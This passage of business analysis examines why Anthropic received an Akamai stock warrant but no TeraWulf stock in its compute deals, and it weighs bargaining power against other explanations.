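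However, relative size does not explain the TeraWulf lease. TeraWulf has far less revenue than Akamai, so the $19 billion it expects from Anthropic is larger relative to its business, yet Anthropic is not reported to have received TeraWulf stock.

Bargaining power could account for the difference. TeraWulf offered a large site with electricity, which was scarce in 2026, and many AI companies would have wanted it. SpaceX offered ready-to-use AI chips. Akamai offered ordinary processors (CPUs) it had not yet installed, and Anthropic already bought computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all rent out CPUs. Anthropic could therefore have taken this order elsewhere more easily than its orders with TeraWulf and SpaceX.

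The size of the September order strengthened Anthropic's position, as did Akamai's need for large customers. Akamai's delivery business was shrinking, and it needed those customers to justify investing new money in cloud computing.

Bargaining power is the explanation that best fits these four contracts, but it is also the hardest to test, because any supplier that gave away stock can be assumed to have been in a weak position. Independent evidence has to come from the other terms of the deal. Akamai seems to have accepted a lower return, which suggests that Anthropic got a low price as well as the warrant, as a customer with good alternatives would. But McGowan's explanation for the difference in returns implies that the size and length of an order also affect its price.
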